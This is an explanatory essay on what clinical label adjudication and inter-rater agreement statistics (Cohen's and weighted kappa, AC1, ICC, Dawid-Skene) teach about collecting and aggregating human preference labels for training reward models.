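# Lessons from clinical label adjudication for collecting human preference data

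## How medical labels and preference labels are made

A medical label is a recorded judgment about what a scan, slide or recording shows, such as "moderate retinopathy" or "no tumour". Competent doctors often give the same image different labels, and medicine has methods for measuring and settling that disagreement. One is adjudication, in which a panel or senior reader takes a second look at a case and decides its final label. Companies that build AI chat systems collect preference labels, for which a person reads two AI answers to the same prompt and records which is better. The companies train their systems on many of these comparisons. The annotators who make them (the term covers anyone who assigns labels, including doctors) also disagree. Whether adjudication would improve preference data depends on why they disagree, and the two types of label are made differently.

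### One retinal photograph

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Screening programmes photograph the retina, and a reader grades this damage, called diabetic retinopathy. A common scale has five grades: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. One sign is a microaneurysm, a small bulge in a vessel wall that looks like a red dot and may fill a pixel or less once software has shrunk the photograph to 299 pixels square. If the dot is instead a haemorrhage, and there is no other damage, the grade rises from mild to moderate.

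Software now does some of this reading. In *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025) counted 36 approved AI products for eye images in Europe, Australia and the United States, most of them aimed at diabetic retinopathy. Developers need labelled photographs to train such products and a reference standard, the set of labels they treat as correct, to test them.

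*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) describes how a team at Google Research and its clinical partners made a reference standard. Three retina specialists first graded each of 1,958 photographs alone. They then reviewed every photograph on which they differed, partly in their own time and partly in live sessions, until they agreed on a grade, which became the final label. The team used the same process to label 3,737 photographs that it used for choosing the software's settings. The 1.67 million training photographs did not go through this process and kept the grades that screening staff and ophthalmologists had already given them.

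Most medical labels take less work to produce. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared software with graders in a national screening programme. Each of 13 health regions had one grader, who was an ophthalmologist, nurse or technician, so each label came from a single reader. In *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy*, three ophthalmologists independently graded 1,001 eyes. The researchers used the majority grade and excluded any eye that received three different grades. The Egyptian survey *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy in patients with diabetes* also used three graders, but a consultant with at least 14 years' experience decided alone on any photograph they did not all agree on.

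A medical label can come from one reader, a majority vote, a senior reader who breaks ties, or discussion to consensus. The choice matters most when a reader is in the minority. Suppose three readers grade a photograph mild, mild and moderate. With a single reader, the label depends on who was on duty. A majority vote makes it mild and discards the third opinion. A senior reader may side with the dissenter. In a discussion, the dissenter can point to a spot the others missed.

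Some methods combine independent labelling, discussion and voting. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, panels of three radiologists labelled each image, then exchanged comments online, anonymously and in random order. A majority vote settled any disagreements that remained after two rounds (up to five in one group). Anonymity was meant to prevent bias, and the online format meant the radiologists didn't have to coordinate their schedules.

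### One pair of AI answers

To make a preference label, an annotator reads a prompt and two answers, usually from AI models, and records which answer is better. In HelpSteer3, a public dataset of about 40,000 pairs, annotators rate each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on one of NVIDIA's language models, describes a training set of 82,000 pairs that combined HelpSteer3 with other human comparisons and with manufactured pairs. To manufacture a pair, the developers had a strong model write a deliberately bad answer and paired it with a good answer from a weaker model, so the preference label was set by how they built the pair.

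The clicks then train a reward model, a model that learns to give any answer a score. The classical way to connect scores with clicks is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

A and B are the two answers, and rA and rB are the scores that the reward model gives them. The left side is the predicted probability that an annotator will choose A. The formula uses the exponential function, exp, to turn the difference between the scores, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. If A's score is higher by 1, the probability is 0.73, and if it is higher by 2, the probability is 0.88. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because only the difference matters. In this plain form, the formula also ignores how strongly the annotator preferred an answer,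 so ratings of 1 and 3 on the HelpSteer3 scale count the same.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices annotators made, by minimising the sum of −log P over those choices. Suppose ten people judge one pair and seven choose A. Taken by itself, that pair fits best when P is 0.7, which means a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the developer first reduces the ten choices to a majority label, "A", the 70:30 split is lost and the model is trained as if everyone had chosen A. No finite gap is then best, because widening the gap always raises the probability of the label. Only the influence of other pairs, or a decision to stop training, keeps the two scores from moving further apart.

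The reward model then replaces the annotator. The AI system writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the system toward answers that score well. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). No step in it requires anyone to re-examine a pair on which people disagreed.

Some developers have moved from the Bradley-Terry form to generative reward models, which produce their verdict as text but are still trained to match human labels. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes one trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on how its rankings and helpfulness scores compared with the recorded ones. The recorded rankings and scores came mainly from HelpSteer3 and from Arena, a site where users vote between two answers. The report calls the recorded rankings "ground-truth", a term that fits a retinal grade better than a preference.

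### What the comparisons are for in 2026

Much of the training signal now comes from sources other than human preference labels. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls reinforcement learning on tasks with "verifiable or rubric-graded rewards" a standard stage of training. As *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains, verifiable rewards suit mathematics and code, where a program can check an answer against a known solution. Open-ended tasks can instead use a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. An AI judge assesses the answer on each criterion, and the results add up to a score. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the developers of GLM-5 apply criteria such as creativity and coherence to chat data, though the survey warns that companies only partly document these practices.

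Human comparisons are still in use. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" first among the jobs that crowd workers do to improve its models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), on Claude Opus 5, mentions preference data used during reinforcement learning but doesn't specify whether people or models expressed the preferences. It adds that feedback users send with thumbs buttons may go into training. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes data from vendors and experienced professionals and a good deal of synthetic data, but doesn't mention preference comparisons. This omission doesn't show that OpenAI has stopped using them, since the form requires only broad descriptions.

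NVIDIA's reports are more specific about where in training the comparisons are used. In April, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) described verifiable rewards as the primary stage of reinforcement learning and RLHF as a separate, later stage to improve instruction-following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. By October the company had changed this arrangement. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports a stage that uses automatic verifiers and a reward model together, followed by several specialist "teacher" models from which the final model learns. One of these, the alignment teacher, was trained chiefly by RLHF, on data that included newly collected preference comparisons. It handled 20% of the prompts in the first round of teaching and 30% in the second, which concentrated on chat quality and vision. Rubrics were used here too, with the reward calculated as the average of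 scores on separate criteria.

Other teams use human judgments indirectly, through reward models that someone else trained. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, used an existing public reward model and collected no new labels. Its developers left instruction-following prompts out of the stage that used this model because it could not reliably detect whether an answer met complex constraints. Any systematic error in the comparisons behind a shared reward model can affect the work of developers who never saw the annotators' work.

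Preference comparisons can also help produce rubrics. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preferences as the two dominant training signals for tasks where no program can check the answer, and notes that researchers have begun to derive one from the other. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a model learned to write a rubric for each research question. When human preferences supplied the reward, the model's rubrics picked the report that people preferred about 65% of the time, compared with about 61% when an AI judge supplied it. The difference is small, but it suggests that the human labels contained information the AI judge missed.

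Preference labels are also used to test reward models. For one such test set, *LegalRewardBench* (2026), legal annotators wrote rubrics, and rules or a model then scored the answers. An annotator checked each pair, and the developers kept only those where the annotator agreed with the automatic preference. This is similar to dropping an eye from a medical dataset because three ophthalmologists disagree about it. The filtering yields clean labels but probably removes some of the hardest cases from the test.

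### Why annotators disagree

In the earlier example of ten people who split seven to three, the formula gives a gap of 0.85 regardless of why the three disagreed with the majority, but the right way to handle the disagreement depends on the reason for it.

A label may simply be an error, meaning that the annotator would withdraw it after a careful second look or on learning a fact they had missed. In the study by Krause and colleagues, a retinal specialist reviewed 193 photographs on which a majority of three ophthalmologists had disagreed with the consensus grade, and noted a likely reason for each disagreement. Missed microaneurysms accounted for 69, and confusion over artefacts such as dust on the lens for 39. These reasons are themselves one specialist's judgements. In preference data, an annotator makes a similar error by choosing the better-organised answer and overlooking that its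 arithmetic is wrong.

Careful annotators can still disagree when a guideline is unclear. The graders used hard exudates, which are fatty deposits in the retina, as a sign of macular oedema, a swelling that threatens central vision. Under the protocol, they were to count deposits within one disc diameter of the centre of vision (the disc is where the optic nerve enters the eye), but some of the specialists had been counting any within two. The project itself used a limit of two for the photographs used to set the software's options and one for the photographs used to test it. Likewise, if annotators must choose the "more helpful" answer and no instruction covers length, one will reward a long answer for thoroughness and another will mark it down for padding.

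Sometimes the material lacks information that the labeler needs. A flat photograph of the retina does not show swelling directly. To diagnose it properly, doctors need stereoscopic images or optical coherence tomography, a scan that shows the retina in cross-section. Without either, even the most careful reader is partly guessing. Similarly, a prompt that reads only "explain inflation" does not say who is asking, so annotators who imagine a ten-year-old will prefer a different answer from those who imagine an economics student.

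Annotators have a value disagreement when they have the same facts and make no mistakes but want different things. In medicine, this affects the grade less than the decision that follows. Two ophthalmologists may agree on every mark in a borderline photograph, yet one refers the patient because a missed case could lead to vision loss, while the other doesn't because needless referrals fill the clinic. In preference labeling, two annotators may compare a blunt reply and a kind reply to someone whose business plan is hopeless. Even if both replies are accurate, one annotator may prefer the blunt reply and the other the kind one, and no further fact about the replies would make them agree.

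Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, use a coarser division. They argue that a project should reduce disagreement caused by slips and unclear instructions, which they call noise, and keep disagreement that comes from annotators' beliefs and experience, which they call signal. Disagreement caused by missing information fits neither category well, since nobody has slipped and the annotators differ only in how they fill the gap. To show how a project can mistake signal for noise, Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who defined television violence so tightly that their annotators agreed closely, but on a result few viewers believed, with *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

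Disagreement between labelers can come from error, an unclear guideline, missing information or a difference in values, and no single procedure will probably resolve all four. A majority vote can correct a slip, unless the readers all miss the same microaneurysm. A senior reader may see more than the others, but on a matter of values, giving that reader the final say only lets one person's preferences override the rest. Discussion helped the retina specialists sharpen their definitions, but it can't supply a scan that nobody took, and consensus about tone may mean only that somebody gave way. These are expectations based on how the procedures work, and we need evidence to determine which causes of disagreement each procedure can address.

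## Measuring agreement between annotators

The simplest way to measure agreement is to have two annotators label the same items and calculate the percentage of labels that match. That percentage is hard to interpret alone, because people who label at random also match some of the time. For example, two annotators who flip coins to choose between two AI answers will match on about half the pairs, and two readers who each mark 5 out of 100 scans as positive at random will match on about 90 of the scans.

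### Cohen's kappa

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for chance, called kappa. Let po be the observed agreement and pe the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement is 1, so the most that two annotators can gain over chance is 1 - pe. What they actually gained is po - pe. Kappa is the second quantity as a share of the first:

kappa = (po - pe) / (1 - pe)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

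Cohen worked out pe by imagining annotators who use each label at their usual rate but ignore the case in front of them. If two annotators each call 5% of cases positive, both will say "positive" by chance in 0.05 × 0.05 of cases and "negative" in 0.95 × 0.95. The sum of the two products is pe.

Suppose two readers screen 100 people for a rare disease:

| | Reader B: positive | Reader B: negative | Total |
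|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: positive | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Reader A: negative | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Suppose two annotators each label 5 of 100 cases positive and the rest negative. They agree on 94 cases, so observed agreement (po) is 0.94. The agreement expected by chance is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.0025 + 0.9025 = 0.905. Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.035 / 0.095, or about 0.37.

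Now suppose two annotators compare 200 pairs of AI answers, and software decides at random which answer of each pair comes first:

| | Annotator B: first answer | Annotator B: second answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A: first answer | 73 | 27 | 100 |
| Annotator A: second answer | 27 | 73 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

They agree on 146 pairs, or 73%. Because the order is random, each annotator picks the first answer about half the time. This makes pe 0.5 and kappa 0.23 / 0.5 = 0.46. The annotators agree much less often than the screening readers, yet their kappa is higher. Comparing a kappa from medicine with one from preference data therefore requires knowing how common each label was in both.

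### Scales, panels and ratings

Plain kappa counts every disagreement equally. On the five-grade retinopathy scale, "mild" against "moderate" then costs as much as "none" against "proliferative". Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version that gives partial credit for near misses. The researcher assigns each pair of labels a penalty, and the formula compares the average penalty observed with the average expected by chance:

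weighted kappa = 1 - (observed penalty / expected penalty)

The choice of penalties can change weighted kappa a great deal. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, analysed how two neurologists sorted 149 patients from Winnipeg into certain, probable, possible and doubtful (or no) multiple sclerosis. The neurologists chose the same class for only 64 patients, and plain kappa is 0.21. But 64 of the 85 disagreements were between neighbouring classes. Weighted kappa is 0.38 if the penalty is proportional to the number of steps between the two labels, and 0.52 if it is proportional to the square of that number. Anyone computing weighted kappa on the HelpSteer3 scale from −3 to 3 also has to decide how much more to penalise a disagreement about which answer is better than one about how much better it is.

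Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators by counting the pairs who agree. Ten people form 45 pairs. If they split seven to three between two answers, 21 pairs agree on the first answer and 3 on the second, so agreement on that item is 24/45, or 53%. The average over all items is po. To calculate pe, Fleiss pooled everyone's labels instead of using how often each person chose each label. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, recommend pooling when most items in a dataset will be labeled by only one person and the team measures agreement on a small shared subset. The team then wants to know how well the procedure works with any annotator, and Cohen's version attributes some of the difference between a strict annotator and a lenient one to chance. They add that the gap between the two versions is usually small and shrinks as annotators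 are added.

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form as weighted kappa, with a distance between labels in place of the penalty. It works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, so it suits crowd work, where few annotators label every item. Alpha falls below zero when labels on the same item differ more than labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found an alpha of −0.203 on one criterion when three psychiatrists rated AI answers about mental health.

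For numerical ratings, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. In its common form it divides the variation in the ratings into three parts and reports the share that belongs to the items:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + leftover variance)

*A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* (Kahan, Feagan and Jairath, 2017) defines the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) by comparing how often two assessors give the same label to the same patient with how often they give the same label to different patients. Agreement across different patients is chance agreement, so for labels with two categories the ICC is equivalent to kappa.

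The ICC also depends on which items the raters see. Suppose the items have a variance of 1 and the raters' disagreements add 0.25. The ICC is then 1/1.25, or 0.8. If a developer collects ratings only for good answers and the item variance falls to 0.25, the ICC drops to 0.5, even though the raters disagree no more than before.

### When one label is rare

The screening readers' 94% agreement with a kappa of 0.37 is an example of the kappa paradox, also called the prevalence problem. Kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance agreement the readers achieved. When nearly every case is negative, chance agreement is so high that a few disagreements remove most of that possible improvement. For two readers and two outcomes, *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives a rule of thumb that the problem starts when one outcome exceeds about 60% of cases, and recommends a different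 statistic above that level.

The low kappa may not be a fault. Artstein and Poesio defend it by arguing that reliability means being able to tell the categories apart, and that a reader who calls everyone healthy would also agree with colleagues most of the time. They show that when one label is rare, kappa is close to the proportion of one reader's positive cases that the other reader also calls positive. Here that is 2 out of 5, or 40%, which is near the kappa of 0.37. The 40% is the more useful number if the purpose of screening is to find the sick.

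Those who find kappa too harsh have proposed two main replacements. One is prevalence-adjusted kappa (often PABAK), which for two labels sets chance agreement at 0.5 whatever the readers' habits:

prevalence-adjusted kappa = 2 × po - 1

The screening readers score 0.88. Since the formula's only input is po, the score carries no more information than the raw percentage agreement. With more than two labels, the same approach sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels, so a team can raise its score by adding labels that nobody uses. Adding three unused labels would raise the screening readers' score from 0.88 to about 0.93.

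The other replacement is AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet devised. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, set out the reasoning behind it. Gwet supposed that readers are certain about some cases and toss a fair coin on the rest, so that chance agreement can only arise where somebody tossed a coin. Nobody can observe how often that happens. Gwet estimated it from the average share of positive labels, m, on the view that an even split of labels hints at guessing. The estimate leads to:

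AC1 = (po - 2m(1 - m)) / (1 - 2m(1 - m))

For the screening readers m is 0.05, so the chance term is only 0.095 and AC1 is 0.93.

Vach and Gerke object that Gwet's chance term, 2m(1 - m), is the probability that two independent readers *disagree*, so it falls as one label becomes rarer, while chance agreement rises. If two readers each call 90% of cases positive and their positive calls overlap as little as possible, they agree on 80% of cases, but their kappa is −0.11 and their AC1 is 0.76. Two readers who each call 5% of scans positive without looking at them would agree 90.5% of the time, for a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of about 0.90. This seems a serious defect in a statistic meant to correct for chance, and Vach and Gerke seem right that AC1 can't replace kappa. A sensible compromise is to publish both statistics with the full table of counts. *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community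 Oral Cancer Screening* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a Fleiss's kappa of 0.921 and an AC1 of 0.981 for three specialists, which are close enough that the choice between them hardly matters.

For preference comparisons in random order, kappa, prevalence-adjusted kappa and AC1 all give 0.46 in the example above, because each answer position wins half the time. But this holds only if the researchers record the label as "first" or "second". Suppose every pair sets a new model against an old one, the new model's answer is always better, and each annotator picks it 84% of the time, with slips that fall at random. Two annotators then agree on 73% of pairs. If the researchers record the choices by position, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.46. If they record the same choices as "new model" or "old model", chance agreement is 73% and kappa is 0. Kappa by position is higher because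 the annotators can pick out the better answer wherever it appears on the screen. Kappa by model measures whether they can pick out the pairs on which the old model did better, and this example has no such pairs.

### Verbal grades

Papers often describe kappa in words, using a scale from Landis and Koch: up to 0.20 is "slight" agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and above 0.80 "almost perfect". Landis and Koch made the scale to discuss their multiple sclerosis example and called its divisions "clearly arbitrary". They did not base it on a study of consequences, such as how many patients get the wrong treatment at a kappa of 0.5. Agreement between the two neurologists in their example changes from "fair" to "moderate" if the analyst switches from plain kappa to kappa with squared penalties.

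Other fields use different thresholds. Artstein and Poesio report that content analysts have generally wanted at least 0.8 and treated 0.67 to 0.8 as good enough only for tentative conclusions. A kappa of 0.65 is therefore "substantial" in a medical journal but inadequate in content analysis. Switching to another statistic can also move the same ratings into a higher category. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, agreement between one pair of raters diagnosing schizoid personality disorder in the same patients was 0.565 by kappa ("moderate") and 0.757 by AC1 ("substantial").

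A threshold is even less useful for training a model. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Dennis Reidsma and Jean Carletta in which agreement scores were poor predictors of how well models learned. Models learned well from very noisy labels when the disagreements had no pattern, but badly from fairly reliable labels when the disagreements had a pattern the model could pick up. A reward model could presumably learn well despite many random mistakes, yet pick up a bias toward long answers from a smaller number of annotators who share it.

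### Two explanations for 73% agreement

High agreement doesn't make labels correct, since annotators may share a mistake or a source of information. The three specialists in the oral cancer study could see the AI system's output during their supposedly independent assessments, which may have increased their agreement. Low agreement is also ambiguous, and the ambiguity matters more for preference data.

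Suppose again that two annotators agree on 73% of pairs. Perhaps every pair has a better answer, everyone is trying to find it, and each annotator succeeds 84% of the time. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.84 × 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.73

Or perhaps nobody ever makes a mistake. On each pair, 84% of people really prefer one answer and 16% really prefer the other. Two people picked at random agree when both belong to the majority or both to the minority:

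0.84 × 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.73

No statistic based on how often annotators agree can separate error from taste here, because both produce the same rate of agreement. Adding annotators doesn't help, since a hundred people will split about 84 to 16 in both cases. The Dawid-Skene model, which estimates each annotator's error rate from the pattern of labels, can't separate them either, because it assumes that each item has one true label.

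An agreement rate of 73% therefore can't show whether adjudication would correct the minority's labels or merely overrule them.

### Asking the same person twice

To separate the two explanations, a project can show annotators some of the same pairs again later. If annotators are right 84% of the time and their errors on the two occasions are independent, they give the same label twice when they are right both times or wrong both times, which again comes to 73%. If they report a stable taste without error, they give the same label 100% of the time. Medical researchers already collect this kind of evidence. In *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, three readers interpreted scans of hip and knee prostheses twice, so the researchers could compare each reader with their own earlier reading and with the other readers.

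Real annotators probably have different tastes and also make slips. Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, describes a model for this mixture, which psychologists developed to study choices between gambles. Let p be the share of people who truly prefer answer A, and e the probability that anyone, whatever their taste, reports the wrong one. Then:

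test-retest consistency = (1 - e)² + e²

The formula for an annotator's consistency does not include p, so consistency alone gives the error rate e. The share of people who *choose* A depends on both p and e, and equals p(1 - e) + (1 - p)e. Suppose different annotators agree on 73% of pairs, as before, and the same annotator repeats their earlier choice on 86%. Then the error rate is about 8%, and true tastes split about 90 to 10. The observed split of 84 to 16 made the minority look larger than it was because some of its votes were errors by people in the majority. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time, which would mean an error rate of 20% under this model.

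All of this assumes that errors are independent from one occasion to the next. But an annotator who overlooks a wrong sum on Monday may well overlook it again on Thursday, and one who remembers Monday's choice may simply repeat it. Both inflate consistency, so errors can be mistaken for real preferences. A real change of mind lowers consistency and can be mistaken for error. Birnbaum cites people who reversed all twenty of their choices between one block of questions and the next, which random errors are very unlikely to produce. Birnbaum's design therefore repeats a question within a single block, with many others in between, and assumes that preferences stay fixed within the block. It then compares blocks to find changes in preference. For preference data, the best interval is long enough for the annotator to forget the pair but short enough that their preferences stay the same.

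Part of the model can be tested, because it predicts that people will switch from A to B as often as from B to A. A clear imbalance counts against it. With more repeats, a researcher can also drop the assumption that both groups make errors at the same rate. In a later experiment, reported in *Dominance and transitivity*, Birnbaum had 220 people judge each choice four times and fitted two error rates per problem.

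An exact repeat also misses some habits. An annotator who always clicks the answer on the left will look perfectly consistent unless the two answers are swapped. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend checking the effects of order and wording as well as repeating questions over time. They also warn that some people have no preference to report. Survey researchers call answers given only because the form demands one non-attitudes. With two options, an annotator with no preference would match their own earlier choice about half the time. Calling the mismatches errors would be misleading, because the annotator had no true preference to record.

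Stable labels can have several causes. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who reads "helpful" as "informative" and another who reads it as "emotionally supportive" will both pass a test-retest check, though they are answering different questions. The retina specialists who counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters instead of one would also have passed. In the case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), much of the disagreement came from stable tendencies of particular annotators rather than random noise. Careless slips are therefore unlikely to have been the main cause there, but the annotators may have had different values or understood the instructions differently.

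To tell errors from legitimate disagreement, someone has to ask annotators for their reasons. *VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a way to do this for a task in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators explained their labels on 500 items, then judged whether each explanation, including their own, supported its label. They withdrew support for some of their own labels, much as a clinician withdraws a diagnosis after a second look. The researchers concluded that there are often errors among disagreements that look legitimate.

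## Statistical models for combining several labels

When several annotators label the same item, a majority vote combines their labels into one, giving careful and careless annotators equal weight. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each annotator's error rates without knowing the correct labels, and use them to weight the labels.

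In their example, five anaesthetists read a standard form for each of 45 patients and rated the patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. One rated every form three times, several weeks apart. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, refitted the model to the same ratings with modern software.

### The Dawid-Skene model

In the model, every patient has a true class from 1 to 4 that nobody observes, and each class has a prevalence, the share of patients in it. Each anaesthetist has an error table, with a row for every true class and a column for every label they might give. In the fit by Pullin and colleagues, the top row of the first anaesthetist's table is for patients whose true class is 1. This anaesthetist labels them 1 with probability 0.86, 2 with probability 0.10, and 3 or 4 with probability 0.02 each.

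If the true classes were known, anyone could fill in the error tables by counting. If the error tables and prevalences were known, the probability of each true class would follow from the labels:

P(true class is t) ∝ prevalence of t × P(first annotator's label if t) × P(second annotator's label if t) × ...

The symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1 across the classes. Neither the true classes nor the tables are known at the start, so the method begins with a guess at the classes, estimates the tables from it, uses the tables to improve the guess, and repeats. This is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm.

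To illustrate the steps, suppose three readers, A, B and C, each label 100 scans as "tumour" or "clear". To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that half the scans show a tumour and that each reader errs equally often on tumour and clear scans, so one accuracy figure per reader can replace a full error table.

| Pattern of labels | Scans |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 47 |
| A disagrees with B and C | 11 |
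| B disagrees with A and C | 21 |
| C disagrees with A and B | 21 |

The calculation starts with the majority vote as a first guess at the correct labels. A matches it on 89 scans and B and C on 79 each, so the first accuracy estimates are 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79. On the other 11 scans, A disagreed with both B and C. If A was right, B and C were both wrong, which has probability 0.89 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.039. If A was wrong, B and C were both right, which has probability 0.11 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.069. The chance that A was right on each of these scans is therefore 0.039 / (0.039 + 0.069), or 36%.

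The next round recounts the accuracies with fractional credit. On each of those 11 scans, A gets credit for 0.36 of a correct answer, and B and C get 0.64 each. The other 89 scans are scored the same way. The estimates for B and C fall to 0.75, while A's barely moves, to 0.88. The chance that A was right when it disagreed with both B and C then rises to 46%, and on the third pass it just exceeds 50%. The procedure, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", eventually settles at accuracies of 0.95 for A and 0.70 for B and C, with a 78% chance that A is right when alone. If those accuracies are correct, majority vote gets about 11 of the 100 scans wrong, and the Dawid-Skene method about 5.

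How often the readers agree with each other is evidence of who is accurate. B and C agree with each other on 58 scans, but each agrees with A on 68. The simplest explanation is that A is usually right. Two readers would not be enough, because they have only one agreement rate, which many pairs of accuracies could produce.

The fit by Pullin and colleagues left almost no doubt about the true class of 40 of the 45 anaesthetic patients. One of the other five had a 60% chance of being in class 2 and a 40% chance of being in class 1. A vote would have hidden that doubt, and the original EM method would have partly hidden it, because it gave probabilities closer to 0 and 1 than a Bayesian fit of the same ratings did. Pullin and colleagues recommend the Bayesian version for that reason.

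Error tables matter most when annotators err in different directions. Pullin and colleagues also analysed five dentists who judged 3,689 teeth from X-rays. Only the fifth dentist saw decay on 789 of the teeth, all of which a majority vote would label healthy. In the fitted tables, the first four dentists were very accurate on healthy teeth and worse at detecting decay, while the fifth was much better at detecting decay than at recognising healthy teeth. When only the fifth dentist reported decay, it could be a false alarm or a cavity the others missed, and the tables give a probability for each.

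The advantage of the Dawid-Skene model over majority voting depends on the annotators. In a simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), with three, five or seven votes per item, the model recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote. The advantage was 3.0 to 3.5 points when no annotator was adversarial, and 8.7 to 10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. The simulated votes were generated independently of one another, as the model assumes, so the gains will probably be smaller with real annotators.

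### How errors shrink a measured difference

Kahan and colleagues worked out what wrong labels do to the result of a clinical trial. Suppose a trial compares how many patients have a heart attack with and without a drug. In each group, the recorded rate is made up of real events that the assessors caught and non-events that they mistook for events:

recorded rate = true rate × (1 - false-negative rate) + (1 - true rate) × false-positive rate

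If the assessors don't know who got the drug, their error rates should be the same in both groups. Subtracting one group's recorded rate from the other's then leaves:

recorded difference = true difference × (1 - false-positive rate - false-negative rate)

A true difference of 20 percentage points appears as 18 if both error rates are 5%, and as 14 if both are 15%. These errors can't create a difference where none exists, but they make a real one harder to detect.

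Voting reduces the errors. If three assessors each wrongly report an event in 10% of non-events, and their mistakes are independent, the vote goes wrong only when at least two of them slip on the same patient:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three assessors make mistakes independently, taking the majority vote lowers the false-positive rate from 10% to 2.8%. If they always make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 10%, because three identical opinions contain no more information than one. Most panels fall between these extremes. The table below uses the beta-binomial distribution, which Kahan and colleagues also used, to model three assessors who each err on 20% of patients.

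| Correlation between assessors | Error after a three-way vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4% |
| 0.10 | 12.9% |
| 0.50 | 18.4% |
| 0.90 | 19.95% |
| 1 | 20% |

Most of the benefit of adding assessors is gone once the correlation between them reaches 0.50. Kahan and colleagues simulated the effect on statistical power, the chance that a trial detects a real difference between treatments. Each simulated trial had 1,000 patients, and half of the control group and 41.2% of the treated group had the event. Perfect labels would have given 80% power. With 20% error rates and a correlation of 0.10, going from one assessor to three raised power from 40.1% to 55.9%. With a correlation of 0.90, power rose only from 39.6% to 39.7%. Even at a correlation of 0.10, going from five assessors to seven added only 3.7 percentage points.

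Kahan and colleagues conclude that more than three assessors will rarely be worth the cost, because published correlations between medical assessors often exceed 0.50. This inference is questionable because published figures usually describe ordinary agreement, which includes cases where both assessors are right. If half the patients had the event, two assessors who err independently on 20% of patients already have a kappa of 0.36, so the 0.10 in the simulation can only describe how far their *errors* coincide. If they err independently on 10% of patients, kappa is 0.64, which is well inside the published range even though their errors are uncorrelated. High agreement is therefore a weak reason to stop at three assessors, and the decision should depend more on whether they tend to be wrong about the same patients.

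Shared errors harm the Dawid-Skene model more than they harm a vote, because the model multiplies the annotators' probabilities as if each label were independent evidence. Suppose A, B and C are each right 84% of the time, but C copies every label from B. B and C then agree on all scans, and A agrees with each of them on 73% of them. The best fit gives B and C an accuracy of 100% and A an accuracy of 73%, so the copying increases the weight of B's mistakes. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, studies this risk with applications to juries, surveys and diagnosis.

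Errors can coincide without any copying if some items are simply harder. An extension called GLAD gives each annotator an ability and each item an easiness, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains:

P(correct label) = 1 / (1 + exp(-ability × easiness))

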